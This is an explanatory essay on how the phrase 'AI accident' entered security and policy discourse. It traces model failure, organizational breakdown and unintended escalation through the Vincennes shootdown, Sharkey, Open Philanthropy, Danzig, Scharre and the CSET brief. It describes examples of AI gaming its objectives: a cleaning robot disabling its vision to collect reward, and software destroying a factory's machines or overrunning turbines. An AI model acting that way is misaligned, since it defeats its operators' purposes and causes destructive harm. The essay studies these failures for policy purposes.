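# How "AI accidents" entered national security and policy discourse

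## What could "accident" mean to engineers, safety scholars and strategists?

"AI accident" refers to unintended harm involving artificial intelligence. Think tanks, defence officials and people drafting proposals for US-China talks adopted the phrase between about 2019 and 2024 without agreeing on a definition. It came partly from machine learning research, where an accident is unintended and harmful behaviour by a system. But safety scholars had long used "accident" for disasters that organizations bring on themselves, and strategists had used it for wars that no government chose.

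"Accident" can have three meanings here. *Model failure* means harm that follows when an AI system behaves in a way its designers or users did not intend. *Organizational breakdown* means harm that comes from how an institution designs, tests, staffs, rushes or supervises a system, whichever component failed last. *Unintended escalation* means that a crisis or war grows beyond what any government wanted. The same event can fit all three, but the meaning people choose largely determines whom they blame and what they try to fix.

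### Model failure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly and use it in the real world. Its six authors, including Amodei and Olah, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper's longer definition covers cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

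"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour and that the system is trained to maximise. Or the designer can recognise good behaviour, but it is impractical to check for it often enough, so the system extrapolates badly from a few examples. Or the objective is right, but the system behaves badly because its training data were poor or because it tries something dangerous while it is still learning.

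The running example in Amodei and colleagues' paper is a fictional robot that cleans offices. Suppose its designers reward it for an environment free of messes. They want a clean office, but the robot could disable its own vision, find no messes, and collect the full reward in a filthy room. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means satisfying the reward formula in a way that defeats its purpose.

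No part of the robot has broken, although in ordinary speech an accident suggests a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which draws on the 2016 categories, uses "accidental" to describe harm that nobody intended and states that a system can cause such harm while carrying out its assigned task effectively.

The definition is deliberately narrow. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, security, fairness, economic and military questions as concerns that AI had already raised, and treated accidents as a separate class of problem. They also wanted to move the discussion away from superintelligent machines and towards practical faults in current methods. So the definition leaves out who approved the deployment, how many people were watching and whether a competitor was about to do the same thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original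 paper's five research problems to real-world uses to find what such frameworks had failed to address. Think-tank writers grouped much the same problems under robustness, specification and assurance.

### Organizational breakdown

An engineer using the 2016 definition looks first at the machine. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that discussions of accidents tend to consider only the last step in a causal chain. They proposed another category, structural risk, for dangers that come from incentives and the strategic environment. A related objection had appeared in sociology 35 years earlier.

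The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. The book grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot work out in time. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators thought it was shut and cut back cooling water that the reactor needed. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems stay small, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both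 complex and tightly coupled, so several minor faults can combine faster than the operators can respond. Perrow called such accidents normal because the structure of the system produces them, even if rarely.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the idea to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared Perrow's view with that of a rival school, which held that well-led organizations with good training and plenty of backups can run hazardous technology almost without error. Sagan found a long run of near misses in the records, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the rival school. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into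 the order to launch, and pilots started for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer drove out and stopped them.

Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's account. Commands had reasons to hide close calls, so they learned little from them, and the extra alarms and backups meant to protect the force created new ways for it to fail. Perrow thought that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear weapons. Critics object that he never gave a firm way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it too easy to find both in any system after it has failed.

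### Unintended escalation

Strategists study the same nuclear cases to see what they might have led to. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, cites the accidents Sagan described as events that created a potential for escalation, or would have done so in a crisis. Escalation here means that a conflict expands or intensifies past a line that matters to at least one side. The monograph distinguishes two ways of crossing such a line unintentionally.

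*Accidental escalation* follows from an event that nobody intended, such as a crew bombing the wrong target, a unit straying over a border or a machine failing. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

*Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on the other. The main text is by the American political scientist Barry Posen, who developed the idea in a 1982 article and a later book, *Inadvertent Escalation*. Posen argued that NATO, fighting a purely conventional war in Europe, would naturally attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. Soviet leaders might then fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and use their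 nuclear weapons while they still could. The RAND monograph adds a historical case. United Nations forces considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene in the Korean War, and China intervened after they drove into North Korea in late 1950.

The two mechanisms need different treatment. Accidental escalation usually starts at the front line, so the monograph recommends training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement, the orders that say when a unit may use force. Inadvertent escalation starts with a government that does not realise it is crossing a line, so threats cannot deter it until it learns where the line is. Governments often dislike explaining where their lines are, since doing so can mean admitting a weakness. No Soviet leader, for example, could have announced that a conventional war would leave the country's nuclear forces exposed.

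How often any of this leads to war is open to dispute. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without authorization from policymakers, though it grants that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. This limits the strategists' claim, but only modestly, because the leaders in Posen's scenario also authorize their actions, under a false belief about what the other side is doing.

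A *confidence-building measure* is a diplomatic step, such as notification, information sharing or an agreed code of conduct, that lowers the chance of war by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces such measures to the Cold War and to the interest even adversaries share in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other and arranged regular meetings to review incidents. But the RAND monograph warns that a state visibly working to prevent inadvertent escalation may signal that it is afraid to fight, and so tempt its opponent to escalate on purpose.

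*Track II dialogue* means talks on matters of state between non-officials of two countries, usually scholars and retired officials. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term in 1981 to distinguish these talks from official diplomacy, or Track I. Because participants are not serving officials, they can try out definitions and proposals that an official could not mention without seeming to make an offer, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

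### One shootdown, read three ways

On 3 July 1988, in the last weeks of the war between Iran and Iraq, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed the 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and missiles, tracked many objects at once and presented them to people who had minutes to decide. This makes the case a fair test of the three meanings, even though Aegis used no machine learning. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes.

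The Airbus left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, 27 minutes behind schedule. Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. An operator on the ship queried the Airbus's transponder, the device that answers a radar signal with an identifying code, and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a different aircraft, parked at the airfield. The operator had left the equipment set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas instead of tracking the Airbus, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. He announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else pursued the possibility.

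Then the crew got the altitude wrong. The tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude in real time; it appeared on a small read-out at the consoles. A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously bend the evidence to fit.

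Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had reported the same verdict from leaks before the findings came out. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still recommended putting the vital data on the large screens and looking at a way to show there whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans for new displays and for psychological testing of Aegis operators. How much the display mattered depends on how much the altitude mattered, and the reviewing officers disagreed about that. Crowe thought the altitude information alone was unlikely to have settled the issue, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been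 pivotal".

*The Fog of War* (2018), a later account that Cox wrote for the US Navy's heritage command, puts more of the blame on the software. Cox says that the computer merged two ships' records of the Airbus under one track number and gave the discarded number to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was told, correctly, that the jet was descending. If Cox is right, the case is much closer to model failure. But the 1988 inquiry looked for a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships and ruled it out, and Cox does not explain the conflict.

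The organizational reading has firmer support, most of it from the U.S. Department of Defense. Task force instructions required crews to label every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered that rule corrected. Commanders had also been under orders not to wait until they were shot at, ever since an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. Vincennes had sailed on five days' notice and so missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. Rogers had then moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given that officer several jobs at once, which left the ship's ordinary air-defence post to an officer whose only qualification was on-the-job training. Crist thought this removed a double check on the operators' reports.

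There had already been a warning on 8 June, when the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight on its way into Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner, and the American embassy apologised. Each ship still had only one radio for the civil aviation band, which it kept on the distress frequency, and retuning the presets could take an hour. The task force first sent its ships airline flight information on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

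Cox adds a detail that seems to fit Perrow's argument. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had worked out from an ordinary radar that the aircraft was an airliner, but he said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes the better picture.

Fogarty did not conclude that the organization had broken down. He judged the ship adequately trained and its battle doctrine sound, found no negligence, and recommended no discipline. His report is still good evidence of organizational breakdown, and his conclusions are what one would expect if Sagan is right about how military organizations treat their own failures.

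Strategists care about what the two governments might have done next. RAND's definition treats an attack on a misidentified target as accidental, even though Rogers meant to fire, because nobody ordered an attack on an airliner. The fight that led up to it looks more inadvertent than accidental, because each side deliberately did something the other could take for an attack. Cox writes that an Iranian boat fired a short burst ahead of the ship's helicopter, probably as a warning. The helicopter crew reported that they were under fire, and Rogers chased the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

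The aftermath was also dangerous. Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and Iranian fighters took off and later circled the wreckage. More than seven hours later, the task force was still reporting a probable F-14, although it knew by then that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had been climbing inside it. He later argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. Iranians, according to Cox, still believe that the Americans shot the airliner down deliberately. No wider war followed, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire with Iraq.

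In 1987 the United States had issued a notice telling aircraft in the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies, which was a sort of one-sided notification. The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations and nothing like the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A better altitude display would not have changed that, and a hotline to Tehran would not have corrected the petty officer.

| Sense | Cause | Responsible party | Natural remedy |
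|---|---|---|---|
| Model failure | The system does something its designers or users did not intend | Designers and developers | Better objectives, testing, displays and monitoring |
| Organizational breakdown | The institution trains, staffs, hurries or supervises badly, or runs a system too complex and tightly coupled to control | The institution and its leaders | Changes to training, authority, pace and incentives; in the extreme, giving the system up |
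| Unintended escalation | An event nobody ordered (accidental), or a deliberate act whose effect on the other side the actor misjudged (inadvertent) | Commanders for the first; governments, often on both sides, for the second | Rules of engagement and discipline for the first; clear thresholds and confidence-building measures for the second |

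## How did the phrase "AI accident" reach policy writers?

The phrase reached policy writers by two routes. AI safety researchers and one of their main funders were writing about accidents by 2015, by which they meant model failure, mostly in systems that nobody had built yet. Defence analysts came to the word through nuclear weapons, missile batteries and stock markets, and they worried more about losing control of a weapon or starting a war unintentionally. The two groups had a funder and several people in common, and by 2021 a think-tank brief was citing both. Lee Sharkey, later an AI safety researcher, had publicly urged the change of vocabulary in 2017, but there is no evidence that he caused it.

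### Sharkey's proposal

People who feared that AI might destroy humanity usually called their subject "AI risk". Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, argued that this language hindered useful conversation and that "AI accidents" would often work better. He took his definition of the phrase from Amodei and colleagues and looked for earlier uses of it.

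The oldest example Sharkey found was in a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *True Names* by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky warned that the more freedom we give a servant to choose how to carry out our wishes, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He compared the danger to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, stories about people who get what they asked for and regret it. The exact phrase appeared later, in 2012, when the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quoted Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as saying that in pessimistic moments he rated an "AI accident" a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. A 2010 comment on the website LessWrong suggested to Sharkey that people in the field had used the phrase a little before that.

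Sharkey objected to the term "AI risk" partly on grammatical grounds. It could mean one particular danger or the sum of all dangers from AI, but safety organizations also used it as a name for the danger they cared about most, a catastrophe caused by a very capable and badly designed system. Someone who worried about biased software but doubted that such a catastrophe would happen then seemed to be denying "AI risk" altogether, which made the two camps look further apart than they were.

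Sharkey used the phrase "AI accident" for events of any size. His smallest examples were a crash caused by a self-driving car's algorithm and justice-system software that its makers had inadvertently trained to be racist. He also included the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and a hypothetical housekeeping robot that is told to cook something for dinner and cooks the cat. His largest was the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary factory AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because it was designed to make as many as possible.

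On this scale, sceptics and believers disagree only about how severe an accident is worth worrying about. A newcomer can start from a car crash and reach the paperclip scenario by small steps, and the word "accident" makes it clear that nobody is predicting a malicious robot. Sharkey thought this would matter most in governments and other hierarchies, where an official who raises human extinction in a meeting may be laughed at. If the meeting is about "accidents", the largest ones are included by default, and anyone who wants to leave them out has to argue for it. He expected the term to help with engineers too, because they talk about car accidents and bridge collapses, not "car risk" or "bridge risk", and so know which events they are supposed to prevent.

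He was open about choosing words for their effect, and compared this to choosing between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention". He also granted that some AI catastrophes would not be accidents, and he did not want to abolish the term "AI risk". He thought the safety community was small enough to change its habits, and that policymakers, journalists and other researchers might then follow.

### What his readers objected to

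Several people who commented on the essay thought the word was appealing because it was imprecise. One pointed out that AI researchers might agree to prevent AI accidents because they were thinking of self-driving cars. Safety advocates could then defend the modest idea when challenged and return to the ambitious one afterwards. This commenter was in effect describing Sharkey's scale, but disapprovingly. The word helps people agree because they don't first have to settle what they are agreeing about. That does little harm if they only want research on badly specified goals, which might be useful at both ends of the scale, but it does more if somebody has to decide which projects to fund.

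Another commenter worried that if governments began to fund AI safety, computer science departments would relabel their work to get the grants. They could describe most of robotics as accident prevention, because robots crash into things all the time. The commenter said that chemists had done the same with nanotechnology in the 2000s. Sharkey thought the risk was low. Some other readers complained that "accident" failed to convey the scale of a possible disaster, and others expected the new term to pick up the same baggage as the old one.

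The most serious objection was that "accident" in ordinary speech means a one-off departure from a system's normal behavior. The systems that safety researchers fear would do harm by working as specified, because any goal we currently know how to write down would turn out badly if a powerful enough machine pursued it fully. Sharkey answered that the 2016 definition covers poor design of any kind and does not require a bug. He was right about the definition, which plainly covers the office-cleaning robot that blinds itself. But the commenter was talking about how listeners would understand the word, and a definition in a technical paper has little effect on that. An official who hears "accident" will think of faults, inspections and repairs, which won't help much if the trouble lies in how people build the systems.

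### A funder that already said "accident"

One reader told Sharkey that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, already used "accident risk" for any danger from AI that was not misuse. It had started speaking of accidents at least two years earlier. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its first report on risks from AI, warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents".

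In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, turned the two dangers into categories in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a longer case for funding the field. Under accident risks he put systems whose formal goals differ from what their programmers had in mind, and systems that fail to notice when circumstances have changed. He wrote that such behaviour might be hard to tell apart from clever behaviour and might never show up in testing. He added that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might skip precautions. A third category covered harms from widespread use, such as lost jobs and inequality. He said Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these because they would probably develop gradually.

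Karnofsky did not think any of this applied to the AI of 2016, and he wrote that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for some kinds of future systems. A year later, Sharkey was using "accident" for car crashes and court software, which is much closer to how think tanks came to use it.

When Amodei and colleagues published their paper that June, Karnofsky recommended it as an account of technical problems "related to accident risk", and mentioned that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also advised on the 2015 report. It is impossible to say who in this small circle took the word "accident" from whom, but the 2016 paper cannot be the only origin, since Open Philanthropy was already using the word in 2015. Not everyone there had settled on it. Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme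 officer for AI, divided the subject into misalignment risks and strategic risks in a talk called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

### A definition for security readers, with an objection attached

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about misuse and accidents in Lawfare, a website read by people who work on national security law and policy. They reported that dividing AI risks into these two categories had become "a prevailing approach in the field". Open Philanthropy had divided the risks this way. Sharkey had wanted a better name for what safety researchers already worried about, and had not proposed pairing accidents with misuse.

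Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined accident risks as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Misuse risks come from people using AI unethically, most obviously with malicious intent, as when someone makes a fake video to cause political disruption. People who worried about misuse looked to other technologies with both civilian and hostile uses, especially biotechnology, while those who worried about accidents asked machine learning engineers for systems that humans can understand and that do not fail badly in new conditions.

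Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accidents both assume that the danger would fall a good deal if one person acted differently. For misuse, that person is a malicious user whose motives or access might be changed. For accidents, it is an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or careful. In many situations, though, replacing that person would barely change the risk, and they called this structural risk. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

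Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the influence ran both ways, and that AI can also change the situation governments face. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines much more closely, the second state would have much the same reason to escalate early in a crisis that Barry Posen saw for the Soviet Union. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. They conceded that nobody yet knew how plausible this scenario was.

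The pressure people are under can also change how they build and use AI, and more careful engineers would not remove it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found career and market pressure behind Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, and they saw similar pressure among states. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could fail but expected the United States to adopt them anyway if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed.

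The same article therefore gave security readers a definition of accident risk and a reason to distrust it. The definition covers only model failure. Structural risk covers much of what it leaves out, including some organizational breakdown and a good deal of inadvertent escalation, but officials can do less about it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that a country can change incentives at home through regulators and liability law, but no authority stands above states. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is, where to set limits, how to monitor them and how to punish violations. An official with a budget can pay for testing next year, which makes accident risk the more attractive category even to someone who accepts the criticism.

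### Danzig and Scharre

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made a related argument to the military eight months before. *Technology Roulette* (2018), his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI. Danzig expected these technologies to produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Emergent effects arise when parts interact, and no part would produce them alone. He predicted that the American national security establishment would on a number of occasions lose control of what it had created.

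Danzig's main argument is that deterrence does not prevent malfunctions. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals partly to make them afraid to attack, but fear of retaliation only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack. Rivals also copy new technology quickly, and Danzig thought their safety standards would probably be lower. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to make loss of control more likely, though he saw no way to estimate by how much.

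CNAS recommended that the military plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and design systems that fail less disastrously and recover faster. It also recommended working with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a pathogen, computer virus or AI system that another country releases by accident could harm Americans too. In this list of threats, "accident" means that something dangerous gets out, as it might from a laboratory or reactor, which is a different problem from a robot following its instructions too literally.

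Danzig put little faith in having a human in the loop, a person with the final say before a weapon fires. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, explains that commanders now see most of a battle on screens. If computers supply all the information, the person approving the shot is hardly an independent check. "Error is as important as malevolence," Danzig said.

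Drawing on Danzig and other sources, Breaking Defense illustrated this with very different cases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile and shot it down, killing both crewmen. The US Army ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and an American Navy pilot died. Danzig's own example of compounding failures was the summer of 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France and his generals told him that the mobilization plan was too intricate to change. In the British jet case, a system failed to do what its makers intended. The misunderstood order is closer to organizational breakdown, and 1914 is unintended escalation in which no machine malfunctioned. It was reasonable for Danzig to group these cases, since deterrence prevents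 none of them, but the grouping is less helpful to anyone who has to decide what to fix.

His report also reprinted six questions that Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, wanted answered before a new programme began. They include how soon a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether America would regret having developed it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the programme. None asks directly how the technology might malfunction. In this circle, then, losing control of a technology meant theft and copying at least as much as model failure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) later found the term "loss of control" in Californian law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but said that decision-makers still lacked a usable shared understanding of it.

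Paul Scharre tied accidents to war more directly. According to TIME, he had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons and had worked at CNAS since leaving the department in 2013. In his 2018 Foreign Policy essay, *A Million Mistakes a Second*, he argued that every army wants machines that react faster than people because they give it an advantage. But he warned, "Accidents could cause conflicts to spiral out of control."

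Scharre drew a comparison with the stock market, where trading algorithms have caused crashes within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Battlefields have nothing similar, so two sides' automated weapons might set off what he called a "flash war". Sharkey had listed the 2010 Flash Crash as an AI accident in its own right, whereas Scharre used such crashes to show how an accident might spread, and the harm he feared was the war that followed. Better testing might prevent the first mistake, but a circuit breaker would have to stop both sides, and hostile armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange to impose one.

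### Links between the two routes

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. According to the funder's page on the grant, *Center for a New American Security*, the main reason was that it broadly agreed with Danzig's concerns, including his belief that the national security community should think more about "risks of accidents". Helen Toner, who investigated the grant, later co-wrote the think-tank brief *AI Accidents*. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so that Danzig could keep presenting his ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad.

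Some of the same people reappeared in later events and organizations. Scharre hosted CNAS's launch of Danzig's report in June 2018, with speakers from IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Matheny left IARPA and in 2019 founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, largely with Open Philanthropy's money, and Toner joined him there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both close to the AI safety community, for support. Zwetsloot was by then also a research fellow at Georgetown.

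The funder seems to have found people who already worried about these risks and helped them reach a bigger audience. The grants do not show that it gave them the word "accident". It described Danzig's manuscript as "already-drafted", so he had reached his main argument before the award, although the money paid for revisions and may have affected the wording. Scharre wrote the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* in February 2016, four months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Open Philanthropy did not support his work on AI and security until October 2020.

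The funder's vocabulary then entered security studies. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation*, a copy of a grant record, describes a $67,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Stanford centre of that name for planning projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition". The phrase combines an AI safety term with technology competition, the usual concern of a security centre.

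The routes met in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), the CSET brief that did the most to put the phrase into a policy title. It cited Amodei and colleagues, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and three works by Scharre, including the essay on flash wars. It did not cite Danzig, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, or Sharkey.

Missing citations are weak evidence, however. Toner certainly knew of Danzig's work, because she had investigated the grant for his manuscript, yet the endnotes don't cite it. Shared examples prove little either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the mobilizations of 1914, as Danzig did, and quoted Robert Work, as Scharre did, but both examples were standard material for people writing about war and technology.

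The same caution applies to Sharkey, whose essay might have influenced people who never cited it. The only visible sign that anyone took his advice is a comment from a public policy student, who was used to getting funny looks for mentioning AI risks and promised to try "AI accidents" on classmates. But Open Philanthropy had been writing about accidents since 2015, and it had funded Danzig's manuscript two months before Sharkey's essay appeared. The framing that reached Lawfare was Open Philanthropy's pairing of accidents and misuse. The evidence shows only that Sharkey's essay preceded the change. He correctly predicted that officials would find accidents easier to discuss than extinction. He had hoped the term would get them to discuss the paperclip maximiser, but Danzig and Scharre were already using the term in policy circles to talk about war.

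## What counted as an AI accident in the think-tank reports?

The CSET brief *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* did not define "AI accidents" in a single sentence. Its first chapter, "What are AI accidents?", explained the term mostly by contrasting accidents with deliberate misuse, such as an attack by a swarm of drones. Many people already worried about misuse, and Arnold and Toner wanted policymakers to worry about "unintended, accidental AI disasters" as well.

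Arnold and Toner used the category broadly. They listed self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition, social media algorithms that promoted harmful content, and racially biased hospital software as accidents that had already happened. They also included fairness, security and military questions, which Amodei and colleagues had kept separate from accidents.

They expected AI to cause more accidents than the space shuttle or nuclear power, because it would be everywhere and because people come to trust a tool that is usually right. They also warned that flawed models could stay in use for decades, just as airlines and federal agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

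Arnold and Toner sorted these accidents into three categories of technical failure. But in most of their illustrative stories, something else also has to go wrong, usually because of something people did.

### Three types of failure

The categories came from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Arnold and Toner thanked Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini for helping develop them. DeepMind's team had used the terms for areas of safety research, and the CSET brief recast each area as a type of system failure.

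A *robustness failure* is a malfunction caused by abnormal or unexpected inputs. One common cause is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. In one scenario, millions of Americans use a phone app to decide whether to see a doctor about possible skin cancer. The developer trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and it is much less accurate on dark skin. Researchers notice the problem only a few years later, after thousands of extra late-stage diagnoses among Black patients and hundreds of deaths.

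A *specification failure* happens when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended, usually because a simple rule captures only part of what people want. In "Microelectronic meltdown", managers at a chip factory tell new software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. The software sends commands that overheat and destroy the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. The packaging line never starts because it has no chips to package, so it cannot have an unplanned outage, but the company goes bankrupt. This is reward hacking, like the office robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing any mess.

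An *assurance failure* happens when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running. Engineers could often test older automated systems exhaustively, or analyse them mathematically to check that they would stay within reasonable bounds. A modern AI system may perform billions of calculations for each action, so companies check a small sample of its decisions by hand. This shows how the system behaves on average but reveals very little about extreme cases. In the tanker scenario, a shipping line installs a vision system that spots obstacles in fog better than any sailor, and captains start to skip the extra lookout. One night the system sounds no alarm, and a tanker hits half-sunken debris off Florida and spills carcinogenic chemicals.

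Assurance does not quite belong on the same list as robustness and specification. A failure of either of those can hurt someone by itself, but poor monitoring only matters once something else has gone wrong. The shipping line's technicians are still trying to work out why the system stayed silent, and calling this an assurance failure explains only why nobody caught the fault. Arnold and Toner also used this category for confusing displays and for operators who trust a machine too much, which brings people into a scheme that is otherwise about software.

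The other two types, specification and robustness failures, can also overlap. In "AI-driven blackouts, part 2", a utility's software runs its turbines past their physical limits during an unprecedented heat wave because its algorithm ignores wear and tear. Arnold and Toner called this a specification failure, but the unfamiliar weather would also make it a robustness failure. They claimed only that failures "often" fit one of the three types.

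### Twelve invented accidents

The brief has twelve scenarios, which Arnold and Toner described as fictional but plausible. They based most of them on real events, which they named in the endnotes. The scenarios are good evidence of what Arnold and Toner counted as an accident, though not of how often such accidents happen.

The table below sorts the stories by the three senses of "accident". A story counts as organizational breakdown only if it mentions a lapse in testing, supervision, security or coordination, because someone looking for bad management could find it behind almost any disaster.

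| Scenario | CSET's type | What goes wrong | Senses involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detector | Robustness | An app misses cancers on dark skin after its developer tests it on the wrong population | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
| Bus ad | Robustness | Driverless taxis brake for Bruce Springsteen's printed face after an update goes to every car at once | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
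| Phantom missile launches | Robustness | American missile defence fires at a glare on the horizon, and China retaliates | Model failure, accidental escalation |
| AI-driven blackouts, part 1 | Robustness | A grid engineer puts test data into a live feed, and a utility's software shuts down power plants | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
| Chemical controller | Robustness | Wind disrupts sensors and the vents stay open while managers start an unscheduled production run | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
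| Insurgents trick targeting system | Robustness | Stolen code lets insurgents disguise school buses as enemy vehicles | Model failure, organizational breakdown, deliberate attack |
| AI-driven blackouts, part 2 | Specification | Software chases profit until turbines fail | Model failure |
| Wall of fire | Specification | Navigation apps send drivers down empty roads in an evacuated area, and a wildfire traps them | Model failure |
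| Microelectronic meltdown | Specification | Software destroys a factory's machines to avoid outages | Model failure |
| AI fails on the high seas | Assurance | A ship's vision system misses debris after captains stop posting a lookout | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
| Ambulance chaos | Assurance | Software floods a few hospitals while dispatchers watch | Model failure, organizational breakdown |
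| Autopilot fights back | Assurance | Faulty wiring misleads an autopilot, which then weakens the pilots' corrections | Model failure |

Model failure appears in all twelve scenarios. Seven also involve organizational breakdown, and one ends in an escalation that neither government wanted. The three specification scenarios are almost entirely model failures, which is unsurprising because a badly written goal can cause harm even without a storm or a careless operator.

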